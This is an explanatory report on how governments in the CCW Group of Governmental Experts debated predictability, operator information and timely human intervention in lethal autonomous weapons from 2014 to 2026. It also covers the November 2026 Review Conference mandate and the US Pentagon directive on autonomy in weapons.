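# Timely human intervention in lethal autonomous weapons: what governments have asked of design, testing and operator information

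## How an autonomous weapon attacks, and where a human can act

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon system that can identify, select and engage (apply force to) a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A person still decides to use the weapon, but sensor readings and software then determine what it hits, where and when. Lawyers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law that protects people in war, count even landmines as "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) also covers close-range defences that shoot down incoming missiles, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area searching for a target. Autonomous weapons may use artificial intelligence but do not need it.

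States negotiate over these weapons in Geneva, in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The definition above follows the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that the group's chair kept revising. Delegations argued over the wording until the last day of talks in September 2026, when the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put on record how to read it. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, he said the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. He also distinguished cases by who picks the targets. If the attacking personnel have themselves identified a particular enemy formation, they have chosen the target. If they name only a class of target, such as a type of vehicle, and the system finds members of that class, the weapon still falls under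 the definition.

### One attack, from planning to impact

In a hypothetical case, a brigade wants to destroy the enemy's mobile air-defence vehicles in a valley. It has a loitering munition that carries a camera, a heat sensor and a warhead. The munition can fly for two hours and destroys itself when it strikes.

*Planning.* The staff draw the search area on a map, set start and end times, and load a target profile. This is a generalised description of a kind of object (its shape, its heat or radar signature, its speed), which the software compares with sensor data. People have the most influence at this stage. The staff can limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, the four limits the GGE on LAWS listed in its December 2025 draft. They can also find out whether people live in the valley or drive through it, and they can choose a different weapon.

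*Activation* is the last human act needed before the weapon can attack. It may coincide with launch, or come later if an operator steers the munition to the valley by remote control and only then switches it to autonomous mode. Until activation, the operator can look at the area again and decide not to activate the weapon. The boundary is not always obvious. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, in den Bosch's briefing to diplomats in New York, asks whether taking the device out of its box counts as human intervention, and answers "Probably not".

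During the search, the munition flies its pattern while its sensors sweep the ground. From this point on, anything that fits the target profile can set off a strike. An operator with a working radio link can shrink the search area, send the munition elsewhere or end the mission. If jamming, hills or the weapon's design prevent a link, the only remaining constraints are the limits set during planning and any mechanism that makes the munition destroy or disable itself when its time runs out.

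*Identification.* The camera picks up a tracked vehicle under some trees. The software compares the vehicle's outline and heat with the target profile and registers a match. If the image is good enough and there is time to study it, someone watching the video could check whether the object is an air-defence vehicle or an excavator, and whether people are standing next to it.

When two vehicles match the target profile, the software selects one according to its programmed rules. Some designs keep the munition circling until an operator confirms the choice. In others, a person can only veto the choice, and in some a person has no part in it.

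During engagement, the munition dives at its target. An operator may still break off the dive if the manufacturer built in that function and the signal gets through. Below a certain height, the munition can no longer pull up, even if it receives the command.

*Impact.* The attack is over. People can inspect the result, hold back the next munition and secure the records.

Errors can enter this sequence at several points, and a supervisor cannot catch all of them. According to the ICRC, performance depends on whether the target profile describes only military objectives, how accurately the sensor detects what the profile calls for, how well the software or fuse triggers the strike, and how accurately the strike lands. A person who checks the video during selection may spot a bad profile or a misread shape, but can do nothing about a warhead that lands thirty metres off. Enemies also use decoys,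 false signals and hacking to cause errors.

Planning also differs in kind from aiming. The ICRC stresses that the users of such a weapon do not choose, and probably will not know, which object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where it will happen. The brigade's staff therefore approve a range of possible strikes at activation.

### What happens if the operator does nothing

The same munition can come with three arrangements for the human role, which differ in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the weapon needs approval for each attack, it does not strike without it. If a human only supervises the weapon, it attacks unless that person stops it. A distracted operator or a broken communications link therefore leads to a strike, unless the designers made the weapon stand down when it loses contact. If the weapon runs without supervision, activating it is the last human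 decision about it. Military writers often describe these arrangements as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

A weapon that can strike only after an operator approves falls outside the definition of LAWS, because the operator intervenes in the engagement. On the chair's reading, however, a munition that can also attack by itself counts as a LAWS even when its crew has set it to require approval.

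According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons today have an operator who watches in real time and can intervene. Many are fixed in place, and most operate where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. They are usually used against missiles, radars and warships. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did to civilians led states to restrict them and later to ban anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. A loitering munition sent over a valley fits this pattern poorly because it moves, attacks rather than defends, and may travel beyond reliable radio range.

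### Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability

The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) records that the draft final report the GGE circulated in July 2026 required four properties of a LAWS. Engineers and diplomats use the terms for these properties loosely, so fixed meanings help.

- Predictability is how well users can say beforehand what the weapon will do, and with what effects, in given circumstances.
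- Reliability is how consistently the weapon performs as intended, which engineers usually state as a failure rate under given conditions.
- Explainability is how far the people responsible can understand why the weapon produced an output, for instance why it matched this vehicle and ignored that one.
- Traceability is how far investigators can later reconstruct the data, changes and decisions behind an output.

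Predictability and reliability are usually mentioned together, but a weapon can be reliable without being predictable. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over, which may just as well strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. In an illustration with invented numbers, the munition recognises that model of truck in 98 of 100 encounters and hits what it recognises. If a valley holds 5 army trucks and 45 civilian trucks of that model, and the munition is equally likely to come across any of them first, the chance that its first strike hits a civilian truck is 45/50, or 90 per cent. If the civilians had left the day before, the chance would be zero, although the munition's failure rate would be the same. A commander who does not know who is on the road therefore cannot predict whom the weapon will strike, even if it is very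 reliable.

The same munition could instead have a faulty fuse, so that 4 in 10 warheads fail to explode, and be sent over a closed airfield where only army trucks drive. The commander can say in advance that any explosion will hit an army truck, and that about four strikes in ten will produce no explosion. This weapon is predictable in its effects but unreliable, and a better fuse would fix it. The first weapon's sensor already recognises the truck, so improving that ability would not solve its problem. Its user needs a narrower target profile or better knowledge of the valley.

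A failure rate also holds only for the conditions under which it was measured. The ICRC notes that weapons face less spoofing, hacking and other countermeasures in peacetime, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict. A rate measured on a test range without these countermeasures may therefore understate how often the weapon would fail in combat.

Explainability matters most with software whose inner workings nobody can follow, which is often the case with machine learning. The ICRC holds that using a weapon whose output the user cannot understand, predict or explain breaks the law, and compares it to "blind firing". Traceability cannot stop the dive, but it can help the brigade find out afterwards what went wrong, before it launches the next munition.

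### The law of attack and the passage of time

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, and three of its principles apply to every attack. Distinction allows attackers to target only combatants and military objectives, and protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, including by doing everything feasible to verify the target.

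One of the precautions applies after the decision to attack. Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

The facts behind these judgements change. In one of the ICRC's examples, an army requisitions a civilian vehicle to carry soldiers to the front, and the vehicle is a military objective only while it is used that way. A soldier who collapses from a wound can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds. A tank remains a military objective, which makes it a far safer subject for a target profile, but a family may walk past it between activation and impact and change whether the strike is proportionate. A soldier with a rifle judges all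 this at about the moment of firing, whereas the brigade's staff must judge at activation what the valley will look like at any time in the next two hours.

The ICRC holds that an attack begins when someone activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that others disagree. It reasons that IHL requires humans to make assessments, which they can do only before the weapon starts to select targets by itself, and that the CCW's protocol on mines already applies several rules of attack from the moment someone lays the mine. The first reason fits an unsupervised weapon better than a supervised one, because an operator with a live picture can keep making assessments during the search. If the attack begins at activation, the duty to cancel it covers the whole two hours, but if it begins only when the software selects a vehicle, the duty covers little more than the dive.

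On either view, the danger has to become apparent to someone. If a munition sends back no pictures, its operator cannot use it to see a family beside the target tank. A patrol or another drone may report the family, but a command to stop then has to reach the munition. States have not agreed whether the law therefore requires people to supervise the weapon during the attack, or only to set careful limits beforehand.

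Additional Protocol I also does not bind every state. The Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 ratifications as of June 2025; the United States signed without ratifying, and Israel, India and Turkey never signed. The ICRC regards the main rules on attack as customary law too, which binds states even if they have not joined the treaty. Turkey told the GGE in September 2026 that accepting the group's text did not mean acknowledging that its formulations reflect settled customary law.

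### The convention, the expert group and consensus

The CCW restricts or prohibits conventional weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It consists of a framework treaty and five protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. It has 128 states parties, and in den Bosch notes that they include all the major military powers, which some other weapons treaties lack. The parties established the GGE in 2016, and it began work in 2017. Under its latest mandate, which ran from 2024 to 2026, it was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", wording that allows either a binding treaty or something weaker.

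The GGE had to work by consensus, which in this forum means that a text passes only if no party objects. Texts that pass therefore have unusually broad support. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia, China, the United Kingdom and Austria all endorse or accept the GGE's final report, which the group had adopted the week before. But reaching consensus also required concessions. At the same meeting, Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had disappeared and that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

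States can also agree on words but disagree about what they mean. Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina (2026), in *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS*, find that states agree that IHL applies to these weapons but differ over how it applies and whether it needs additions. The report creates no law. In November 2026 the CCW's Review Conference gave the group a further mandate for 2027 and 2028. It left open whether the eventual instrument will be binding, according to the Turkish outlet Anews.

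Three demands recur in these negotiations. Designers should build the weapon from the start to behave predictably and reliably. Commanders and operators should know how it works and what surroundings it will operate in. A human should remain able to act in time, even when the attack comes hours or days after activation.

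## What the Group of Governmental Experts asked for, 2014 to 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014. *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, an overview by the policy observatory Digital Watch, traces the talks to 2013, when the parties asked their chairperson to convene an informal meeting of experts. The GGE took over in 2017, and its papers vary widely in authority.

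Reports that the GGE adopts by consensus carry the most weight, and delegations quote them for years, although they are not legally binding. A chair's summary, sometimes annexed to a report, is the chair's own account of the debate, and no state has to endorse it. A rolling text is only a draft. Some clauses in these documents restate treaty rules or customary law, which bind states whether or not the document is adopted. How firm a requirement is therefore depends on the kind of document, whether the clause repeats existing law, and the verb, since diplomats negotiate hard over the difference between "must", "should" and "can".

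### From a campaigners' paper to agreed principles

The clearest early statement of the three demands came from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article on reviewing new weapons. Its paper on human control for the experts' meeting of April 2016 listed key elements that included predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, and timely human action with the possibility of timely intervention. These elements depend on each other, because an operator who knows little about the weapon or the place cannot tell when to intervene, and good information about the weapon is of little use if the weapon behaves erratically.

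Two years later the GGE took up parts of this in a weaker form. Its 2018 report held that humans must retain responsibility for the use of force. This could extend to intervening in a weapon's operation if IHL compliance required it, but only as far as possible or feasible. The report and its annexed chair's summary also reflect a scheme that divided the human role into stages, from political direction before development, through testing and deployment, to "use and abort" and an assessment afterwards. The scheme includes both the engineer who designs the weapon and the operator who aborts its attack, but it does not settle how much either must do.

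In 2019 the GGE agreed on eleven guiding principles, which the CCW's parties endorsed that November. Under principle (b), humans remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Principle (c) leaves open the form and stage of human-machine interaction, as long as the weapon's potential use complies with the law. Principle (e) concerns the legal review of new weapons, and principle (g) calls for risk assessment and mitigation in design, development, testing and deployment. None of the eleven contains the words "predictable" or "reliable", or requires that a person be able to stop an attack.

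The principles have nonetheless lasted. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the talks on 2 September 2026, the British delegate asks the group to bring its clause on legal reviews closer to the wording of principle (e). Seven years after their adoption by consensus, the principles were still the safest text for a delegation that wanted to avoid new commitments.

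The 2022 report mainly restated existing law and added little on the three demands. The 2023 report went further, concluding that states must ensure compliance with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). To do this, the group said, states should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation when necessary, and should train and instruct operators. Staff set these limits before the attack, so they do not give anyone a way to interrupt it.

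### The rolling text of December 2025

In 2024 the chair began to combine the elements of a possible instrument into a single draft. The version of 18 December 2025 shows the requirements as they stood before the final bargaining. Its opening lines describe the wording as provisionally agreed, with no consensus on any part until the whole text is agreed. The chair explained his latest changes to observer states, international organisations and civil society groups in an online consultation on 28 January 2026 (Acheson, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*).

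The clauses that bear on the three demands differ in strength.

| Clause | Verb | Content |
|---|---|---|
| III.2 | "It is prohibited" | No use of LAWS whose effects in attack nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires |
| III.7 A | should | A responsible chain of command and control; a human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics |
| III.7 B | should | Users can adequately anticipate and control the effects, with limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements |
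| III.7 C | should | The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention |
| III.7 D | should | Timely deactivation, or mechanisms by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself, or both |
| III.7 E | should | A defined perimeter, and use only against "military objects" |
| III.8 | must | States take all of the above into account in design, development and use |
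| IV.4 | should | People understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and expected effects, through testing, guidance and training |
| IV.5 and IV.6 | should | Measures against unintended bias and against automation bias |
| V.3 | should | Understandable interfaces, guidance and instructions, and training |

Clause III.2 is the strongest of these and comes closest to a rule on predictability. Its test depends on the circumstances of use. The clause would forbid a commander to send the truck-hunting munition from the earlier example over a road full of civilian trucks of the same model, but it could allow the same munition over a closed airfield. This is sensible law for commanders but a poor specification for engineers, who do not know where the weapon will be used.

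Under clause III.4, which dealt more directly with the makers of weapons, states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring LAWS that they cannot use in compliance with IHL. States could keep or acquire a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. The clause covered only weapons that are unlawful in any use and set no standard for those whose lawfulness depends on where and how a commander uses them.

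The list of measures in III.7 includes the phrase "inter alia" ("among other things"), so a state could add others. Clause III.7 C rules out a munition that rewrites its own task, expressly including through machine learning during the mission. Suppose the munition in the valley is looking for tracked air-defence vehicles and finds that certain lorries often drive beside them. It could not add these lorries to its target profile unless a human intervened. The word "significantly" in the clause allows small adjustments, such as a detour around a hill.

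The decisive clause for timely intervention is III.7 D, under which states should ensure that LAWS "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism that ends the weapon's operation without human action. The clause is weaker than it looks because "and/or" makes the two safeguards alternatives. The brigade's munition would satisfy it with no radio link, as long as it destroyed itself after two hours. But if a bus full of civilians stopped beside a target vehicle after forty minutes, nobody could call the munition back. Only a stop command can protect people who are in the valley during the search, because self-destruction protects those who arrive afterwards.

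The clause also requires timely deactivation without giving an interval or a point in the attack by which to judge what is timely. A command that arrives ten seconds after an operator sends it may be early enough during the search but far too late during the dive. The December text does not require anyone to watch the weapon either, so a state could provide the stop function without having an operator in place to use it.

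Clause III.7 E is also loosely drafted, since the term in IHL is "military objectives". The ICRC cites the clause as an earlier form of a stricter rule that would restrict LAWS to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The stricter rule would exclude vehicles that an army has only requisitioned temporarily.

The demand for good design rested mostly on III.8, under which states "must" take the other clauses into account. A designer can take a requirement into account and still fail to meet it. The December text does not contain the words "predictable", "reliable", "explainable" or "traceable". It addressed their substance in terms of whether users could anticipate and understand what the weapon would do.

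IV.4 and V.3 both call for guidance and training, and V.3 also calls for interfaces that people can understand. Training should cover what the autonomous functions can and cannot do in the circumstances in which the state expects to use them. These provisions concern general knowledge about the weapon. No clause explicitly requires anyone to tell the operator about the surroundings of a particular attack, such as whether people live nearby. That duty follows indirectly from the existing duty to take precautions and from III.2, since nobody can anticipate an attack's effects without knowing who is there.

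### Four words enter the draft

The group met again in March 2026. Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, describes that session as the final stretch before the finishing line. The UN disarmament office's document list (UNODA, 2026) includes a further rolling text of 5 June and a draft final report of 7 July. Paragraph 39(c) of the July draft contains the four words that were missing in December.

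As the ICRC described it in August, paragraph 39(c) of the July draft required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable", and the weapon's operation to be traceable and explainable. The ICRC wanted to keep the paragraph and read it together with paragraph 32, the successor of III.2. Paragraph 32 prohibited weapons with effects that nobody could foresee, and 39(c) named properties that would make effects foreseeable. This was a change for designers, because it gave them properties of the weapon to work towards. The July draft also called for tests in realistic and variable operational environments. The ICRC regretted that the draft no longer included the restriction to military objectives by nature.

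The chair then revised the paragraph again. According to the United Nations transcript of his explanation, he removed "adequate" because delegations had complained about ambiguous terms. He also extended predictability from the weapon's operation to its effects, which he thought the earlier version should have covered. Both changes made the clause stricter. Because he had split other paragraphs, the clause was numbered 40(c) by the time delegations argued about it on 2 September.

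Several states defended the clause. Mexico said the terms gave the text more legal consistency and laid a foundation for human control and accountability. Spain called predictable, explainable and traceable systems cornerstones of compliance with IHL, and Peru took a similar view. Panama said that it, like a very large number of other states, wanted 40(c) unamended. Ukraine argued from the user's standpoint that anyone responsible in the chain of command has an interest in a predictable and reliable weapon, so the clause was common sense.

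Australia, France, Singapore and Japan wanted to restore the qualifier, as either "adequately" or "sufficiently", and the United Kingdom asked for "sufficiently" before "predictable". Australia's delegate gave the fullest reason, saying that the weapon needs to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its functioning and effects within the law. Singapore pointed out that the United Arab Emirates and others were still asking which standard of predictability and reliability the clause set.

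There is a good case for the qualifier "adequately", because no weapon behaves as intended every time. A clause that demands predictability without qualification is either impossible to satisfy or open to the objection that it can't be meant literally. "Adequately" at least raises the question of what the weapon has to be adequate for, and Australia's answer ties it to a particular attack and its legal limits. But the word also leaves the answer to the state that uses the weapon. Neither version contained a failure rate or a test condition, so a manufacturer would have learned that reliability matters but not how reliable the weapon had to be.

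The United Kingdom objected to "traceable" for a different reason. Its delegate said the word may suggest tracing a weapon back to the commander accountable for it, whereas in technical usage it concerns reconstructing how an output was produced. She considered this closely related to explainability and proposed mentioning explainability alone, but she did not object to keeping the concept of traceability if the text tied the two together.

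Her reading of the technical term is right, but in practice a weapon can be traceable without being explainable, or the reverse. Even if a munition records every camera image and match score, investigators may still be unable to say why its neural network mistook an excavator for an air-defence vehicle. A simple magnetic fuse keeps no record, though everyone understands why it fires. If the text had mentioned only explainability, it would have contained no request for a record.

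A joint statement by Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security offered a way around the dispute. The speaker agreed with critics that the meaning of the four terms was uncertain, but rejected the claim that they have nothing to do with existing law. Commanders cannot take precautions or weigh civilian harm unless they can foresee an attack's effects, so IHL presupposes predictability even though its treaties do not name it as a separate requirement. The speaker then showed where the draft already contained the substance of each term:

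- predictability in the ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate
- reliability in the clauses on stable performance, testing and biased data
- explainability in the requirement that people understand the weapon's use and effects

Traceability was the exception, so the two institutes proposed a new sentence in the paragraph on investigations, under which states should keep records such as operational logs. They argued that this addition would keep the substance of 40(c) even if 40(c) itself were removed.

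The same debate also covered the wording of neighbouring clauses. The chair had dropped "realistic" from the clause on simulations in his latest version, and Australia and Mexico wanted it restored. The United Kingdom preferred to require simulations only "when necessary", because a state might establish a weapon's performance by other means. Ukraine asked for "must" instead of "should" in the paragraphs on bias, arguing that precautions in attack are a duty. The United Kingdom also wanted the training clause to mention those who operate LAWS in particular. When the chair presented that clause, he had said that the personnel who control the system are not necessarily the same people as the wider chain of command.

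### The draft of 3 September

The next morning the chair circulated a revised draft. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he kept the four terms, now in paragraph 39. He acknowledged that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of IHL and that there was no shared interpretation of them. Because the paragraph mattered greatly to many other delegations, he added explanations of what each concept required in this context.

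The chair also weakened the same paragraph in another place. Earlier versions had asked states to ensure that people understood the weapon's capabilities and effects, while the new wording asked states to ensure only that people can understand them. He explained that understanding itself is difficult to guarantee, which is true. But it matters to the brigade's operator whether the state has to check that she understands the munition or only has to give her a manual from which she could.

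The chair also deleted the successor to III.4, the clause on manufacture, stockpiling and transfer. Some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. He left the matter to possible future negotiations, and Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

Many delegations could accept the result. South Korea was ready to accept it as it stood, and Canada and Brazil spoke of a "landing zone". Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against diluting it further. Russia, however, said several points still needed work. The United States thought the main task was to check whether the text stated the law correctly, and wanted legal principles clearly distinguished from everything else. The four terms could fail that check, because even their supporters could not cite a treaty article that contains them.

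### What the adopted report kept

The group adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) by consensus on the night of 4 to 5 September. Human Rights Watch, which followed the session as an observer, reports that the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, design and development, or ethical considerations. The organisation names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions.

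Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty and had urged states to keep these passages, so it is useful to compare its report with other accounts. The chair's summary at the preparatory meeting a week later, recorded in the United Nations transcript, is consistent with the report. He said the measures to reduce risk rest on the requirement that the weapon's use, and its expected effects in different circumstances, "can be understood". He mentioned none of the four terms. Austria's complaint at the same meeting about deleted paragraphs and last-minute changes is also consistent with the report.

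The two accounts differ on which law the final text refers to. Human Rights Watch writes that it refers only to IHL, where the draft had referred to international law in general. The chair spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict", which is close to wording the United States had proposed earlier in the week. According to the United Nations transcript of that debate, Norway understood the American wording to include human rights law as far as it applies in armed conflict. If the chair's summary follows the adopted wording, the scope is somewhat wider than Human Rights Watch suggests.

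The outcome is clearly weaker than the July text on the first demand, reliable and predictable design. The difference from the December text is smaller, because that text also lacked the four words. It did, however, include III.8, the duty to take the requirements into account in design and development. The 3 September draft still contained a successor to III.8, with new wording on what it did and did not cover. If the adopted report does not mention design or development, this link between the user's obligations and the engineer's work has disappeared or lost its purpose.

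Legal reviews remained, and Turkey's delegate referred to them as paragraph 37 on the last evening, according to the United Nations transcript. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires parties to conduct such reviews during a weapon's development. A state that reviews a weapon properly has to ask what effects it will have, so reviews can still address much of the predictability question.

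The second demand, information for users, came through better, though in the softer form of effects that people "can" understand.

It is harder to establish what happened to the clause on timely deactivation. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, lists the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon among the components of human control in the draft. This was the last of four measures, after the chain of command, the operational limits and the rule on mission parameters. On 3 September the chair split the first measure in two, which would have moved the others down by one letter. On the last evening Turkey cited paragraph 36(d) as the rule on mission parameters, which matches the new order. If the deactivation clause survived, it would then be 36(e).

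The available accounts suggest that the final text still contains some provision on deactivating the weapon. The chair announced no deletion of it when he went through his changes on 3 September, and Human Rights Watch does not include it in its list of what the final text lost. In his later summary, the chair also said the report specifies how people exercise control and lists relevant measures. But none of these accounts quotes the adopted clause, so they do not establish whether it still contains the word "timely" or still lets self-destruction replace a stop command. Readers who have to apply the clause can check both points in paragraph 36 of the report.

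The clause has limited force even on the most favourable assumption. The ICRC pointed out during the session that it concerned what a user *can* do and did not oblige anyone to do it, and argued that states should therefore not dilute the measures further. Israel read the whole list as practical tools for specific circumstances. Norway thought the chair's introductory sentence made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, and considered this a clever compromise. Ireland proposed going beyond deactivation by requiring humans to retain the capacity to act on their judgement during the operation, but Singapore and Israel objected.

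December's list of limits on operations had included the number of engagements a weapon may undertake by itself, but the chair's suggestions in the final week left this out because "scale of operation" already covered it. Nigeria, Norway and the ICRC asked him to restore it. Norway argued that if a weapon needs fresh authorisation after a set number of strikes, its results stay closer to what the commander intended at activation. A munition that destroys itself on impact can strike only once, but for an armed drone with eight missiles, the limit would create a point at which a human has to decide again.

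Turkey interpreted the word "must" in the adopted text as reflecting obligations that each state already has, not creating new ones. Its examples of paragraphs where this applies included the one on legal reviews but not paragraph 36. It also stated that 36(d) allows the weapon to act within parameters a human has authorised, for instance to navigate or protect itself, and that nothing in the report requires states to share source code or training data. The last point matters for explainability because outsiders would often need that material to check why a system chose a target.

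### The General Assembly and the Review Conference

While the GGE worked by consensus in Geneva, states also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions can pass by majority vote. In resolution 78/241 of December 2023, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on autonomous weapons, and 152 states voted in favour. A year later it set up informal consultations in New York through resolution 79/62, which received 166 votes. The resolutions do not bind states and contain no technical requirements for weapons, but they show how many governments want rules and let states outside the CCW take part.

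In Geneva the number of states in favour of negotiations also grew. Brazil delivered its *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) on behalf of 39 parties to the CCW and three observer states. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties. That is a majority of the 128 parties, but the forum decides by consensus, so a majority cannot open negotiations.

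The GGE's report recommended that the Review Conference of 16 to 20 November 2026 consider and endorse the set of elements, without prejudice to future discussions, and decide by consensus on the group's further work. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, went further, calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

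The conference ran into the early hours of Saturday, 21 November, and agreed to give the group two years. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the group is to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which relies on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that the parties agreed on the verb "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". A majority had supported a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one.

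The new mandate still goes further than the previous one, because the group's task is now to produce an instrument, whereas from 2024 to 2026 it could only formulate elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding text was still possible. She also recalled that the Secretary-General had wanted such a text concluded by the end of 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

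The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on immediate negotiations for a binding instrument. It reminded states that 163 states had called for the negotiation of an instrument in a resolution approved in October by the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. It also repeated that a binding instrument should ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restrict all others.

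## Where states and the Red Cross disagree about the human role

The states that agreed in November 2026 to develop an instrument have yet to settle what a person must be able to do once a weapon is active. The ICRC, the campaigners and many governments want a person to still be able to intervene. Other governments think limits set before activation can be enough, at least for some weapons in some places. Hardly anyone takes an extreme view. The campaigners do not ask for a person to steer the weapon all the way to its target, and the military powers do not defend weapons without limits.

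### Direct and indirect control

In May 2025 the GGE's chair circulated a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". He asked whether control has to be direct, or whether indirect control, including control before the weapon selects a target, can suffice in some situations. Human Rights Watch replied that nobody could answer this properly without knowing what "direct" and "indirect" meant. The chair's paper implied that a "kill switch" was a form of direct control and pre-set parameters a form of indirect control, but it did not make clear whether there were other forms.

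For the brigade's loitering munition, the kill switch is a radio command that ends the search or breaks off the dive, and the parameters are the search area, the two-hour limit and the target profile. A stop command works only if the link is working, someone is paying attention and there is enough time. Parameters work without these conditions, but they cover only what the planners thought of. If the staff did not know that villagers hold a market in the valley on Thursdays, the munition will search above the market for as long as its limits allow.

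Human Rights Watch added that a kill switch gives meaningful control only if the operator has enough time to use it. A rule that only requires a stop control gives a designer very little guidance, because whether the operator has enough time depends on the munition's speed, the video delay and the operator's reaction time.

The organisation similarly argued that parameters become less effective the further ahead someone sets them. It wants humans to exercise control at the time of the attack, "not long before", because whoever uses the weapon must weigh civilian harm against military advantage in surroundings that change quickly.

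This standard depends on when an attack begins. If it begins at activation, as the ICRC holds, an officer who sets the limits and immediately activates the munition has exercised control at the time of the attack, even if the strike follows two hours later. Human Rights Watch evidently means a stricter standard that requires a judgement about a particular strike based on current facts. To make that a rule, drafters would have to limit the time between the judgement and the strike, or require someone to look at the target again.

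### The American formula

The United States has used its own wording since 2012. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an internal directive that binds the American armed forces, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) notes that this requirement does not demand constant control and that the phrase has no agreed definition. American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement changes with the weapon's environment.

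The latest published version of the Pentagon's directive dates from 25 January 2023, and the Congressional Research Service (2026), the research arm of the US Congress, still listed it as the most recent in March 2026. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year. News coverage up to early December mentions no new version, so the 2023 text was probably still in force, but anyone who has to comply with it can check the Pentagon's directives website.

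The directive requires weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must either end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. Because either option is enough, as in the GGE's December 2025 clause on deactivation, a munition that nobody can call back can still comply by destroying itself on time.

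The directive counts human error, jamming, decoys and unforeseen battlefield situations, as well as malfunctions, as possible causes of failure. It also treats unacceptable civilian harm as an "unintended engagement", even if the munition hit the right tank. Designers must minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but the glossary defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and the directive gives no figure for what is acceptable.

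The clause requires operator interfaces to be easy for trained operators to understand, to give clear feedback on the system's status, and to include clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. That feedback could consist of the munition's position, battery charge and mode. The clause does not require a picture of the target's surroundings, which the operator would need to notice civilians nearby.

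The directive also incorporates the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. This principle is the closest the directive comes to a general stop requirement, but it applies only to AI capabilities and sets no time limit for stopping them. A munition that dives at the correct tank just as a family walks past is arguably behaving as intended, so the principle may not cover the case in which an operator would most want to stop it.

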